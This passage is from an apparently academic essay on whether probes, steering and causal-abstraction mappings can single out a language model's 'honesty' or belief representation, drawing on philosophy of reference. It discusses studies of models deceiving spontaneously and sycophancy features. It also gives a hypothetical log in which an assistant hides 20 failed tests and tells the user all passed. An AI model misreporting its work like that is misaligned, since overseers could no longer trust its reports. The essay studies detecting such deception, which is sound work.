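The denial experiments also qualify the case for training on varied data. When Moustafa and colleagues compared fabrications, omissions, exaggerations and a mixture of all three as training data, the mixture was never the best. Al Zami and colleagues likewise found that pooling 150 role-play questions gave a worse direction than the best single family of questions. Ying and colleagues' joint probe did well on kinds of lying that were in its training data, whereas these two studies tested on kinds that were not. Varied training data helps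 a probe detect the kinds of lying it includes, but apparently does not help it pick up what all lies have in common.

### Deception without an instruction

Overseers worry mostly about models that deceive without being told to. Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, compared this with instructed deception in Llama-3.1-70B. Some prompts told the model to fabricate or omit a fact, while others only described a situation in which it had an incentive to do so.

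The directions for instructed and spontaneous deception had a cosine similarity of 0.52 for fabrication and 0.44 for omission, compared with about 0.01 for random directions. Probes trained on spontaneous deception classified 98 per cent of the instructed examples correctly. Probes trained on instructed deception classified at most 89 per cent of the spontaneous examples correctly, and they performed poorly at identifying the type of deception, classifying only 16 per cent of the fabrications correctly.

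Steering showed the opposite pattern, at least for fabrication. On prompts that offered only an incentive, the model's average fabrication score was 6 out of 100. Adding the direction from instructed deception raised it to 85, while adding the one from spontaneous deception raised it to 46. The best directions for steering came from the last token of the prompt, where a probe could barely detect spontaneous deception (53 per cent accuracy).

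Luikham labelled the instructed replies according to the instruction, but had another language model judge the spontaneous ones by their content. That judge sometimes marked a reply as an omission because it left out a detail, even when it contained everything the user had asked for. Some of the difference between the two directions may therefore reflect the difference between deceiving someone and giving a short answer, rather than two partly overlapping realizers in the model, one for obeying an order to deceive and another for deceiving on its own initiative.

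## Why matching the data does not single out one structure

Much of the disagreement about honesty came from the labels. But even if everyone agreed on the labels and ran every test they could think of, more than one structure could still pass. Philosophers have a general argument for this, and a recent theorem extends it to neural networks.

### Newman's and Putnam's arguments

In 1928 the mathematician Max Newman criticized Bertrand Russell's view that we can learn only the structure of the world from physics, meaning how things are related but not what the things or the relations are. Suppose we know only that a world contains three things and a relation that puts them in order. A spoon, a stone and a hat fit this description, because we can define an ordering relation by listing the pairs it holds between: spoon and stone, spoon and hat, and stone and hat. We could do the same with any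 three things, so we learn from the description only how many things there are.

Between 1977 and 1981 the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that a similar problem remains even if we start from ordinary sentences and know which are true. We can change what the words refer to without changing the truth value of any sentence. For example, a small language might have names for Paris, Vienna and Tokyo, the predicate "is in Asia" and the relation "is north of". Paris is slightly further north than Vienna, and both are well north of Tokyo.

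| Expression | Ordinary reading | Reassigned reading |
|---|---|---|
| "Vienna" | Vienna | Paris |
| "Paris" | Paris | Tokyo |
| "Tokyo" | Tokyo | Vienna |
| "is in Asia" | Tokyo | Vienna |
| "is north of" | Paris–Vienna, Paris–Tokyo, Vienna–Tokyo | Tokyo–Paris, Tokyo–Vienna, Paris–Vienna |

We get the reassigned reading by replacing Vienna with Paris, Paris with Tokyo and Tokyo with Vienna throughout the ordinary one. "Tokyo is in Asia" is still true, because "Tokyo" now refers to Vienna and Vienna is on the new list for "is in Asia". "Paris is in Asia" is still false, because "Paris" now refers to Tokyo, which isn't on that list. "Paris is north of Vienna" is still true, because it is now about Tokyo and Paris, in that order, and the new list for "is north of" includes that pair. Sentences without names also keep their truth values. "Some city is north of all the others" is still true,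 but because of Tokyo rather than Paris.

The same happens with every sentence, because the names and the lists change together. Three objects can be arranged in 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 ways, so the language has six such readings, and every sentence in it has the same truth value on all six. Adding "Tokyo has more people than Vienna" would not rule out any of them, since we could rearrange the list for "has more people than" to match.

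A natural objection is that "Vienna" refers to Vienna because people who lived there or visited it passed the name on. Putnam replied that this is "just more theory", because we can also reassign the reference of "passed the name on". In *Reference Magnets and the Grounds of Intentionality*, Chalmers explains why this reply fails. He follows David Lewis in taking Putnam's argument to refute only the theory that every word gets its reference from descriptions that speakers accept. An outside constraint could fix reference just by holding, even if no one had described it. Chalmers doubts that causal history is the right constraint, and Lewis preferred naturalness, but both conclude that some outside constraint is needed.

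### When does a network implement an algorithm?

An overseer who labels a model's internal states can reassign the labels in much the same way. But reassigning labels seems harder in networks than in languages, because researchers can change one internal state and observe what happens to the others.

Hilary Putnam in 1988 and John Searle in 1992 argued that if running a program only requires states that can be matched to the program's states, almost any object runs almost any program. If a rock passes through states r₁, r₂ and r₃ while a program passes through A, B and A, we can map r₁ and r₃ to A and r₂ to B, and the rock has "run" the program. The standard reply was that an object's causal structure must also make it do what the program would have done from other states, and the rock's does not.

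Causal abstraction makes this answer precise. It starts with an algorithm, which has named variables, and a mapping from the network's states to the values of those variables. Under that mapping, the network implements the algorithm if intervening on matching parts always gives matching results:

mapping(network after an intervention) = algorithm after the matching intervention

The interchange interventions used to look for a representation of a city's country test this on a sample of inputs. Intervention accuracy is the percentage of interventions after which the network gives the answer the algorithm predicts.

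Psychologists have a task that makes a good example. A child sees two pairs of pictures, perhaps two shapes and two faces, and has to say whether the pairs are alike in containing matching or non-matching pictures. An obvious algorithm has three variables:

- B₁ is 1 if the shapes match and 0 if they don't.
- B₂ is 1 if the faces match and 0 if they don't.
- The answer is 1 if B₁ = B₂ and 0 otherwise.

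Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, describe a circuit that solves the task differently. One part, D₁, records whether the shapes match. Another, D₂, computes the answer directly from all four pictures. The output copies D₂ and doesn't depend on D₁, and no part of the circuit records whether the faces match.

Yet we can map the algorithm onto this circuit by setting B₁ equal to D₁ and making B₂ 1 exactly when D₁ = D₂. When both pairs match, D₁ and D₂ are both 1, so B₁ and B₂ are both 1. If we then change B₁ to 0 and leave B₂ alone, the algorithm's answer becomes 0. In the circuit, D₁ must become 0, and so must D₂, because otherwise B₂ would change. The output copies D₂, so it also becomes 0, as predicted.

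Every other intervention works too, but the change to D₁ contributed nothing. The mapping converted "change whether the shapes match" into "overwrite the answer", which is bound to change the output.

### The theorem

In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that such mappings exist almost everywhere. Their mappings reversibly recode the activation at each layer as a list of numbers of the same length. Some of these numbers stand for the algorithm's variables and the rest are spare. To intervene on a variable, we recode the activation, replace that variable's numbers with their values from another input, convert the result back into an activation, and let the network continue. Distributed alignment search (DAS), the method that researchers used to find a city's country, is the special case where the recoding is linear.

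The theorem makes five assumptions:

- It is possible to list the inputs one after another, as we can with all finite strings of text.
- Different inputs always produce different activations, at every layer.
- At every layer, each possible answer has some activation that would lead to it.
- The network is wide and deep enough to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one number to spare in each layer.
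- The network solves the task, so without interventions it gives the same answers as the algorithm.

Given these assumptions, some mapping makes every interchange intervention produce the result the algorithm predicts. In this sense, any network implements any algorithm for the task it solves. The assumptions are fairly mild. For example, Sutter and colleagues prove that a transformer (the kind of network behind current language models) with random weights almost certainly gives different inputs different activations, provided it computes with unlimited precision.

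The proof uses the mapping as a codebook. Suppose a network reads one text about Vienna and one about Paris, and answers "Austria" and "France". The mapping could recode the Vienna activation as (1, 1) and the Paris activation as (2, 2), and we could call the first number "the country". Either number identifies the text, so we can read the country from the first.

Copying the first number from Paris to Vienna gives (2, 1). Neither text produces this combination, so we can convert it back to any unused activation. We choose one from which the network answers "France". Similarly, we convert (1, 2) to an activation from which it answers "Austria". Both interventions now succeed, regardless of how the network arrives at its answers. If we had swapped the two activations, the second number would have represented the country instead.

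The full proof does this for every input and every layer. There are always enough distinct codes, because we can list the inputs but cannot list all the real numbers. There are also always enough unused activations. A network's output changes smoothly, so a whole region of activations leads to each answer.

A mapping built like this can be so irregular that neighbouring activations get completely different codes. Sutter and colleagues compare it to extreme overfitting. The theorem guarantees that a mapping exists, but not that anyone could learn it from a limited number of examples or that a learned version would work on new ones.

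### Perfect scores on random networks

Their experiments show that researchers often can learn such a mapping. They trained small networks with three layers of 16 neurons on a numerical version of the task with two pairs. With linear mappings, the algorithm that compares each pair separately was a good fit for the first layer but a much worse fit for the third. Earlier researchers had found the same pattern, which seemed to show where the network makes the comparisons. With flexible non-linear mappings, accuracy was nearly perfect at every layer, so the pattern disappeared. Even an untrained network with random weights reached more than 80 per cent accuracy.

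They also tested Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The models had to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right answer is "Juana". The algorithm has one internal variable, which records whether the person giving is named first or second. The researchers trained each mapping on a million interventions at the middle layer and tested it on new sentences.

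Intervention accuracy was 100 per cent on models with random weights, at every size. These models can't do the task, so they don't meet the theorem's last assumption, which makes the experiment in that respect more worrying than the theorem. A random model's activations still contain information about the names, and some changes to those activations make it output one name instead of the other. A flexible mapping can learn to connect that information to those changes. If the overseer knew only the score, they would conclude that the random model keeps track of who is giving what to whom.

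Not every mapping could be learned. In the task with two pairs, the mapping for an algorithm that stores a copy of the first item stayed at about 50 per cent accuracy, no better than guessing. When trained on only 1,000 examples, this mapping exceeded 99 per cent accuracy on them, but with 1.28 million it never exceeded 55 per cent, even on the training examples. It probably lacked the capacity for a codebook of that size.

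### Thousands of explanations for one small network

Flexible mappings are not the only reason that more than one structure can match the data. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied networks so small that they could list nearly all the candidate explanations. Their first example had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. We can compute XOR as "A or B, but not both" or as "A without B, or B without A", which give the same results through different intermediate steps. Allowing three levels of logical operations, the researchers counted 56 distinct algorithms for XOR.

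Researchers chose two algorithms for computing XOR and searched a network with six hidden neurons for groups of neurons that could stand for the intermediate steps. They found 159 mappings with perfect intervention accuracy, including some for each algorithm. They also worked in the other direction, deleting parts of the network, and found 85 circuits that still computed XOR. On average, each circuit's neurons could be labelled as logical operations in 535.8 ways that were consistent with the activations, giving 45,543 labelled circuits in total.

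When they repeated the experiment with hidden layers of two to five neurons, the median number of labelled circuits rose with layer size from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect mappings rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2 per cent of the networks had exactly one perfect mapping, and none had exactly one labelled circuit. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

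These totals exaggerate the disagreement. Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible if they place the same algorithm in different neurons. But a network may compute something in one layer and pass it on to the next, and explanations that point to different copies are not rival theories. The two algorithms for XOR are a clearer case of conflict, because their intermediate steps differ.

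Encouragingly, networks trained to compute several logical operations at once had significantly fewer explanations, for up to four operations. A network with more to do has less room for spare structure. Language models do many things but are also vastly larger, and the experiments don't show which of these differences would have the greater effect.

It may not matter that several explanations fit the data. Méloux and colleagues point out that physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that posit different underlying quantities but make identical predictions. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) go further and reject the assumption that a network has one true decomposition. Biologists study organs, cells and molecules without asking which level is the real one. Williams and colleagues recommend judging a decomposition by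 how well it supports understanding, prediction and intervention.

This is good advice about levels of description, but it does not resolve the XOR case. An account of the heart and an account of its cells can both be true, whereas Méloux and colleagues found contradictory accounts of the same behaviour at the same level of description. An overseer also cannot assume that two structures with the same score are interchangeable. In the game with allies and rivals, two probes with perfect scores on allies gave nearly opposite results on rivals.

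### Allowing only linear mappings

The theorem does not apply if we allow only linear mappings, and there is an independent reason to prefer them. Each layer of a network begins by computing weighted sums of the numbers in the activation, so later layers can easily use information that lies along a direction. Geiger and colleagues consider this a decent heuristic for which information the rest of a system can use.

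Sutter and colleagues tested the restriction on networks whose algorithm they knew. They used two equivalent formulas, "(p and q) or (q and r)" and "q and (p or r)", where p, q and r are each true or false. The formulas always give the same answer but have different intermediate steps. The researchers trained one network to use the first formula by forcing chosen neurons to hold the values of "p and q" and "q and r". At the second layer, the first formula scored perfectly with linear mappings, while the second scored about 75 per cent. In another network, trained to use the second formula, the first scored about 65 per cent. With non-linear mappings, the difference between the formulas' scores almost disappeared in one network and disappeared completely in the other.

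This is the best evidence in favour of the restriction, because the linear mappings gave the right answer and the non-linear ones did not. But the researchers had put each variable in its own set of neurons, which is the easiest arrangement for a linear mapping to find. The experiment does not show whether ordinary training arranges variables like that. Geiger and colleagues cite small recurrent networks in which a vector's direction encodes a symbol's identity and its length encodes the symbol's position in a sequence, an arrangement that a linear mapping would miss. Geiger and colleagues knew of no such case in a large language model, so linearity may be a reasonable assumption for these models, but it is unproven.

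Assuming that models represent concepts linearly rules out the absurd codebooks, but even if the assumption is true, it still leaves several plausible subspaces. Méloux and colleagues found 159 mappings for XOR that used groups of the original neurons without recoding the activations, which is a stricter limit than linearity. Researchers using linear methods also found five truth directions at right angles to one another, all accurate across domains.

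### Simpler mappings and new inputs

A more flexible policy is to allow any mapping but penalize complexity. In the largest Pythia model that Sutter and colleagues tested, an eight-layer non-linear mapping was nearly perfect throughout training, while the linear mapping became nearly perfect only once the model had learned the task. They say this makes them inclined to trust the linear result, but they can't formally justify doing so. Researchers who trained probes had debated the same issue some years earlier and never settled it.

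One proposal from that debate is to add the bits needed to describe a mapping to the bits needed to correct its mistakes, and to prefer the mapping with the smallest total. If a linear mapping takes 1,000 bits to describe and 500 to correct, its total is 1,500. A non-linear mapping that takes 1,300 bits to describe and 100 to correct has a total of 1,400, so it is preferred. But these figures depend on the code used to describe the mappings. In a code that makes descriptions of non-linear mappings 20 per cent longer, the second total is 1,560 + 100 = 1,660, and the linear mapping is preferred.

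More data reduces this problem when one mapping is more accurate. With ten times as many examples, the linear mapping's mistakes would take 5,000 bits to encode and the non-linear mapping's 1,000, so the non-linear mapping would have the lower total in either code. More data doesn't help when two mappings are equally accurate, because their totals differ only in the length of the descriptions. Perfect mappings for XOR are equally accurate by definition, and Méloux and colleagues report that simplicity did not single one out. They also reasonably ask whether one extra neuron is a good enough reason to reject a completely different algorithm.

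Testing on new inputs seems less arbitrary. Sutter and colleagues first tested Pythia on new sentences, but these could include names from the training sentences. When they tested with entirely different names, the non-linear mapping failed on the random model but remained perfect on the trained one, where the linear mapping also did reasonably well. This removes their most striking example, and an overseer should insist on such a test.

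But how much a requirement to generalize rules out depends on which new cases we include. When the non-linear mappings for the two formulas were tested on fresh inputs, both algorithms still scored almost perfectly. Those inputs came from the same random process as the training inputs, whereas the new names were a different kind of test. Everyone agrees that a model's grasp of who gave a mango to whom shouldn't depend on the names. For honesty, the obvious new cases are role-play, omissions and deference to experts, and researchers disagree about the correct labels for those.

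HyperDAS's safeguards, such as its small linear subspace and one-to-one token matching, combine several of these restrictions and have the same strengths and limits.

### What the explanation is for

Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem's conclusion. They define implementation relative to a class of allowed mappings. On their definition, if we allow every mapping, every sufficiently large network implements every algorithm for its task, and each mapping gives us real control over the network. But they think that not every true claim of this kind explains much.

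They argue that such a mapping would give us nearly all we could ask for if we cared about only one fixed set of inputs and outputs. But we see only a small sample of a system's behaviour and want to predict the rest, including what it will do after further training. We also often have only a vague idea of what the task includes. If a child solves the task with shapes and faces by comparing each pair, we expect the child to manage shapes and arrows too. We don't expect this of the circuit that computes its answer in one step. On their account, a good mapping uses structures "native to how the system works", so that new inputs produce the right values in them.

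They also give a reason not to always choose the mapping with the best fit. A network might judge correctly whether two faces match, except for one mismatched pair that it treats as matching. An algorithm whose variable means "matching" predicts the network's behaviour almost perfectly, while one whose variable means "matching, or else this particular pair" predicts it perfectly. If we always preferred the perfect fit, we could never say that the network had made a mistake about the faces. An overseer who wants to find the model's representation of a city's country has to allow for the model being wrong about some cities, and so must sometimes prefer a structure that fits slightly worse.

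Geiger and colleagues are right that prediction matters more than fit to past cases, but their response to the experiments overgeneralizes. They say Sutter and colleagues could not learn the necessary mappings even with multi-layered reversible networks. That is true of the algorithm that copies the first item, but for most of the other algorithms the mappings were learnable and scored very well.

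Their account also leaves open which mappings are allowed. They expect this to vary between brains and artificial networks and from one task to another, and they tie it to what we want to explain. We therefore still choose a structure when we choose which mappings to allow, but the choice is no longer arbitrary, because we can test a mapping's predictions and find that they fail. Suppose one overseer wants to predict lies told for gain and another wants to predict false statements of any kind. Each could find a mapping that predicts well, but the two mappings might pick out different structures, and prediction alone would not determine which of them is *the* honesty feature.

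### What follows from the arguments

Newman's argument, Putnam's argument and the theorem all support the same kind of conclusion. If a structure only has to fit a given body of sentences, activations or interventions, and we may choose the mapping freely, then more than one structure will fit. An overseer therefore can't infer from a perfect score that a method has found the model's version of a concept.

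There may still be a right answer even though matching the data does not single one out. In the example of the three cities, we conclude that something other than the truth of our sentences connects "Vienna" to the city, not that the word might refer to Paris. To conclude that no fact settles the matter, we would also have to assume that only a match with the data could settle it.

The experiments give a reason to doubt that premise. Sutter and colleagues know that the random Pythia models haven't learned to track who is giving and who is receiving, because nobody had trained them. They know which formula each of their small networks uses because they trained it to use that one. In both cases, facts about where the structure came from distinguished the candidates when intervention accuracy could not. Nobody has built an honesty variable into a language model in this way, so the relevant facts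 for honesty, if there are any, will be harder to find.

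## What else could settle which structure is meant

If several structures inside a model fit the same data, an overseer needs a further reason to call one of them "the country" or "honesty". Philosophers of language face the same problem with ordinary words, and their proposals apply to models with little change.

### The job a structure does

Perhaps "honesty", applied to a model, names whatever plays a certain role in it. The philosopher David Lewis made this idea precise in *How to Define Theoretical Terms* (1970) for words that scientists introduce with a new theory. In *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications*, he illustrates it with a detective who explains how X, Y and Z committed a crime. If the story is true with Plum as X, Peacock as Y and Mustard as Z, those three people realize the story. If no other three people do, "X" names Plum.

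For a single new word t, let T[x] stand for everything the theory claims about it. Lewis's definition is then

t = the y such that, for every x, T[x] is true if and only if x = y

So y must be the only thing that fills the role. Lewis held in 1970 that if two things fill it equally well, the word names neither. But if nothing fills it exactly, he allowed the word to name whatever comes closest, provided it comes close enough. The other words in T, such as "city" and "causes", keep their usual meanings, so the definition relies on more than pure structure and avoids Newman's objection.

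For a city's country, T might be the claim that the model sets x when it reads the city's name, that x determines what the model outputs about the country, and that the model works out the continent from x. If the model also keeps a later copy of the country that it uses only to answer questions, this job description picks out the earlier structure, which seems right even though the later copy would get the better Iso score.

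The job for honesty has at least two parts. The structure should indicate whether a reply is honest, and changing it should make replies more or less honest. In the earlier example with two numbers per activation, steering along the best detector, (2, 0.5), lowered the model's own honesty score, −x + 2y. If T requires the same direction to be the best detector and to raise this score, no direction satisfies T.

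We could relax T to require only an AUROC of at least 0.91 and some increase in the model's score. Then (2, 1.2), with an AUROC of about 0.93, qualifies, as do (2, 1.5), with about 0.92, and every direction between them. The word "honesty" again fails to name anything, this time because too many directions qualify. An overseer could single out one direction by deciding how much weight to give detection relative to steering, but the word's meaning doesn't determine that weight.

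A better solution is to use a separate term for each structure, just as Lewis's detective needed three names because three people committed the crime. An overseer could replace "the honesty feature" with two terms, a "sensor" that indicates honesty and a "lever" that changes it, and have T describe both and their connection. Each term might then have exactly one referent. This wouldn't settle what the original phrase referred to, and some philosophers would say it referred partly to each.

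Job descriptions don't rule out the codebooks, the irregular mappings that can make almost any network appear to implement almost any algorithm. If T requires only that interventions on x have the right results, a codebook satisfies T too. Lewis's definition works only if x ranges over a limited class of structures, and it doesn't specify that class.

### Natural candidates

In two papers from 1983 and 1984, Lewis suggested that more natural things are better candidates for being meant, whatever speakers do. For example, green is a more natural property than "grue", which applies to objects people have come across if they are green and to all other objects if they are blue. Everything anyone has ever called "green" is also grue, but it would be absurd to conclude that "green" might mean grue.

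Lewis treated the basic properties of physics as perfectly natural, and any other property as less natural the longer its shortest definition in terms of them. In *Lewis on Reference and Eligibility*, Williams (2011) proposes adding up these lengths for all the words in a language. The correct interpretation is then the one that best balances a low total against fit with how people use the words. This gives Lewis a reply to Putnam's argument, because an interpretation on which "Vienna" refers to Paris needs longer definitions, which specify every ordinary referent and then the rearrangement as well. Philosophers call the natural candidates reference magnets.

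Williams's most persuasive example is "mass". Before the twentieth century, physicists used the word in ways that fitted both rest mass and relativistic mass, which also includes kinetic energy. Physicists now usually mean rest mass, which doesn't depend on the observer's motion, and it seems right to say that Newton was talking about rest mass too. If words for a model's internals work the same way, "honesty" could refer to one direction rather than another simply because that direction is more natural.

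Lewis may not have believed in reference magnets. In *Lewisian Meaning without Naturalness*, Schwarz (2006) points out that Lewis described them while accepting Putnam's assumptions for the sake of argument. In Lewis's own theory, conventions determine when people may utter whole sentences, and no further fact makes one assignment of referents to individual words the correct one. Naturalness mainly helps determine what people believe and want. Someone who orders mushroom soup probably doesn't want soup that turns into a kangaroo when nobody is looking, although everything the person does is compatible with wanting it. Schwarz thinks ordinary assumptions about what people want already rule out the kangaroo, so Lewis could have dropped naturalness without losing much.

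Weatherson, in *The Role of Naturalness in Lewis's Theory of Meaning*, gives naturalness a larger but still indirect role. It affects which beliefs are reasonable, and so which beliefs we should attribute to people, and so what their words mean. Weatherson also doubts that this is the kind of naturalness physicists discover. We can reasonably generalize about the colour of emeralds after seeing a few, even though colours play no central part in the laws of nature.

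On Schwarz's or Weatherson's reading, naturalness helps establish what the overseer had in mind. That helps rule out a codebook, since hardly anyone who asks for a model's representation of honesty has one in mind. But it can't settle which of two directions is meant if the overseer has never thought about either. Only a true reference magnet could do that, and reference magnets have serious problems.

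Williams observes that nobody has any idea how to define "shoe" or "string" in terms of microphysics. We could also count the properties studied by biologists and geologists as perfectly natural, but Williams doubts that this would let us define artefacts or concepts that mix description with moral evaluation. Honesty is a standard example of such a concept.

We could instead say that some properties are simply more natural than others, with no definitions and no numbers. Then it is unclear how to rank interpretations of several words at once. Suppose A, B and C are three ways of matching directions to words, and their naturalness differs from word to word:

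| Word | Most natural | Middle | Least natural |
|---|---|---|---|
| "honesty" | A | B | C |
| "candour" | B | C | A |
| "accuracy" | C | A | B |

Structure A beats structure B on two of the three words, B beats C on two, and C beats A on two, so no structure wins overall. Williams takes this problem from voting theory.

Another question is why naturalness should settle what is meant. Williams (2010), in *Reference magnetism and the reduction of reference*, imagines a philosopher who measures the simplicity of definitions in a language whose basic words stand for rearranged properties. By that measure, a rearranged interpretation is simpler than the ordinary one. Williams argues that the choice between this measure and the usual one may be a convention, though perhaps one convention is objectively the best.

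Chalmers's diagnosis seems the most sensible. "Gold" refers to an element, and not also to fool's gold, because people who learn the facts judge that they meant the element. They were already treating gold as a natural kind, which they don't do with Canberra. If naturalness could override such judgements, "Europe" might refer to a neat rectangle and we would all be wrong about its borders. On this view, naturalness helps to determine what "honesty" refers to only to the extent that people use the word as they use "gold", and they probably don't. If people were told that the tidiest structure in a model ignores misleading omissions, most would say that the structure isn't quite honesty, rather than conclude that such omissions had been honest all along.

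### Natural for whom?

Anyone who applies naturalness to activations has to choose a standard for it, and there are at least three to choose from.

Physics doesn't help settle which structure is meant. The directions (0.6, 0.8, 0) and (0.8, −0.6, 0) each define a weighted sum of the same numbers, which a chip stores as electrical charges. A definition of either direction in terms of charges would be enormous, and any difference in length between the two definitions would mostly reflect how engineers had laid out the chip's memory.

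Human standards are easier to apply but give little guidance. Williams considers counting a property as natural if English has a word for it. By that standard, the most natural candidate for "mass" is mass, but this doesn't tell us whether mass is rest mass. Similarly, having the word "honesty" doesn't tell us which direction in a model to choose. If French speakers apply "vert" to slightly bluer things than English speakers call "green", an English standard would also wrongly favour green as the meaning of "vert".

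The model's own standard might be how easily its later layers can read a structure, and this can conflict with our standard. For a person watching a game of Othello, "black stone" is a simple property and "stone belonging to whoever moves next" is a strange one, since it changes at every turn. Yet probes on OthelloGPT were far more accurate for the second property. In the network's terms, "black" resembles grue because it means "mine" on one player's turns and "the opponent's" on the other's.

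Ease of reading is also the best reason to dismiss codebooks, because a later layer could hardly decode one. But a layer can read any direction with a single weighted sum, so all directions are about equally natural by this standard. We could favour directions that involve few neurons, but rotating every activation in the toy model and adjusting the later layers to compensate would change which direction involves the fewest neurons without changing the outputs. Looking at which information the later layers use seems more promising.

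### What the model uses

*Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) gives three conditions for a pattern of activations to represent a property. The pattern must carry information about the property, the model must use that information in its task, and the pattern must be able to misrepresent the property. An example illustrates the third condition. If a model rejects "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, a researcher might suggest that it mistook "waltzes" for a verb, but this explains the error only if something in the model can represent a noun as a verb.

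To test for use, Harding proposes removing the information and checking whether the model does its task worse. A probe g turns an activation h into probabilities, and the entropy H measures how uncertain they are. If a probe gives a reply a 90 per cent chance of being honest, the entropy is 0.47 bits. If it gives 50 per cent, the entropy is 1 bit, the most uncertain it can be. An intervention a removes information about honesty if

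H(g(a(h))) > H(g(h)) for every plausible probe g

Harding requires this of every plausible probe because researchers don't know how the later layers decode an activation and shouldn't expect any single probe to decode it the same way. The test can therefore show that a layer represents honesty, but it doesn't select one direction in that layer as the representation. An overseer might get a definite answer about whether a layer represents honesty, even if there is none about which direction does.

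Even the first answer depends on which probes count as plausible. Harding suggests linear probes that are no larger than necessary, and calls the full list of plausible probes an open problem. The intervention must also leave the rest of the activation unchanged, which is hard even for grammar. In "The man with the children waves at us", an intervention on whether the nouns are singular or plural could also disturb the model's analysis of which noun goes with the verb. Separating honesty from confidence and tone is probably harder than separating these grammatical features.

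Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, puts more weight on behaviour. For Yetman, a state represents a feature if it carries information that the system can exploit, exploiting it enables the system to behave robustly in relation to the feature, and the state helps to cause that behaviour. Yetman deliberately doesn't require the behaviour to succeed. A traveller who always holds a map of Toronto upside down will reliably get lost, but still has a map. This is the right result for lying, because a model that reverses a stored fact whenever it talks to a rival needs an accurate record of the fact to do so.

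The map also carries information about the ink available at the printer's, but it doesn't represent the ink, because the traveller does nothing related to ink. This requirement excludes many accidental correlations, but not a second map in the traveller's other pocket. Several states can meet Yetman's conditions at once, and *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (2025) warns that a feature might not have a single representation in a model.

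### Standards for belief

An overseer who wants to know whether a model is honest needs to know what it believes. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four standards for calling an internal structure belief-like:

- **Accuracy:** it is mostly right on subjects where the model should know the answer.
- **Coherence:** it gives consistent results for rephrased, negated and combined sentences.
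- **Uniformity:** researchers can read it in the same way whatever the subject.
- **Use:** the model relies on it as one relies on a belief.

Accuracy isn't enough to determine which structure "true" refers to, because researchers can test it only on settled facts. On such facts, "true" nearly always coincides with "true and easy to check online" and "believed by most Westerners". Some early truth probes passed an accuracy test but then failed on negated statements.

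Requiring coherence rules out probes like those, but not all others. If a model gives a high score to "Paris is in France" and to "Proust was French", it should also give one to the two sentences joined by "and". A structure that tracks what is true in some imaginary world would pass this test perfectly. To test whether the model uses a representation, researchers could push its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood and ask it what to take out in the rain. If it now recommends a newspaper instead of an umbrella, it was probably relying on that representation.

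Uniformity is the most revealing standard, because Herrmann and Levinstein openly base it on what is useful to us. A model that stored the truth about cities in one place and the truth about plants in another would still track the truth in some sense, but it would have no single representation of belief. If researchers later found a rule that predicted where to look for each subject, the same model could meet the standard. So whether a model has a belief representation depends partly on the tools we have for reading it.

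This result is odd if the goal was to discover a fact about the model alone. Herrmann and Levinstein would accept it, since they want a structure that can usefully play the role of belief for the people studying the model. They also say that structures meet the four standards to different degrees. An overseer might then have to choose between a structure that is more accurate and one that the model uses more, and Herrmann and Levinstein don't assign weights to the standards.

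Models do fairly well by these standards. *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads* (Mendozza and Søgaard, 2026) applied all four to linear probes. Large models scored well on accuracy, and steering along the probes' directions reliably changed their behaviour, but coherence was only moderate. Probes trained on varied data found truth directions that were consistent across subjects. Results were positive both in the residual stream and in single attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, with the heads particularly encouraging. This is good evidence that models have something like beliefs, but not that only one structure in each model qualifies, since both kinds of location gave positive results.

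Belief may be a better target than honesty. If researchers could identify what a model believes, they could define an honest assertion as one that matches the belief, and look for the belief and the assertion separately. They would still have to decide how to treat role-play and misleading omissions, which depend on what the model is trying to do as well as on what it believes.

### Interpreting the whole system

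Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, wants to recover a model's goals along with its beliefs. Finding concepts isn't enough, Chalmers argues. If the concepts "kill" and "humans" are both active, the model may be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Even a complete sentence could be something the model expects, something it wants or something it is supposing for the sake of argument. Chalmers therefore proposes thought logging, a system that would list an AI's most important beliefs, goals and other attitudes as it works. For the assistant that ran 200 software tests, an entry might read:

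A model judges, with credence 0.99, that 20 of the 200 tests failed. Its goal is for the user to think that every test passed, and it writes, "I ran the tests and 180 passed."

An overseer with a log of the model's beliefs, goals and actions could recognize a deceptive omission without finding an honesty feature. The same omission would not be deceptive if the model's goal were only to keep the answer short. Honesty would then be a pattern in those beliefs, goals and actions rather than a separate structure.

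Chalmers also distinguishes between a trait of a model and a concept that the model uses, a distinction that many searches for honesty overlook. Researchers at Anthropic found a feature in one of their models that was active when the model was being sycophantic, and they named it after sycophancy. But a person can flatter others without having the concept of flattery, so the feature may reflect a trait of the model and not a concept that it uses. Similarly, a structure that is active when a model is honest need not be active when it assesses whether someone else is honest. An overseer who wants to monitor the model should look for the trait, but the description "honesty" covers both the trait and the concept.

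The idea of solving for beliefs and goals together comes from Donald Davidson and Lewis. Davidson asked in 1973 how an interpreter could use behaviour alone to work out what a stranger believes and means. A year later, Lewis imagined an interpreter who knew every physical fact about a man called Karl and had to derive Karl's beliefs, desires and meanings from them. Nobody has ever had that much information about a person, but developers have nearly that much about a model, since they can inspect every activation and rerun any input. Chalmers wants to start from these computational facts and relevant facts about the model's surroundings, and apply a theory of what gives internal states their content.

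No complete theory of this kind exists. Most theories appeal to information (what a state correlates with) or to use (what the state causes). Chalmers thinks information works well for perception but poorly for abstract concepts such as democracy. He thinks use handles abstract concepts better but often leaves several interpretations open. Many philosophers now combine the two, and researchers do roughly the same when they train a probe and then test it by intervening.

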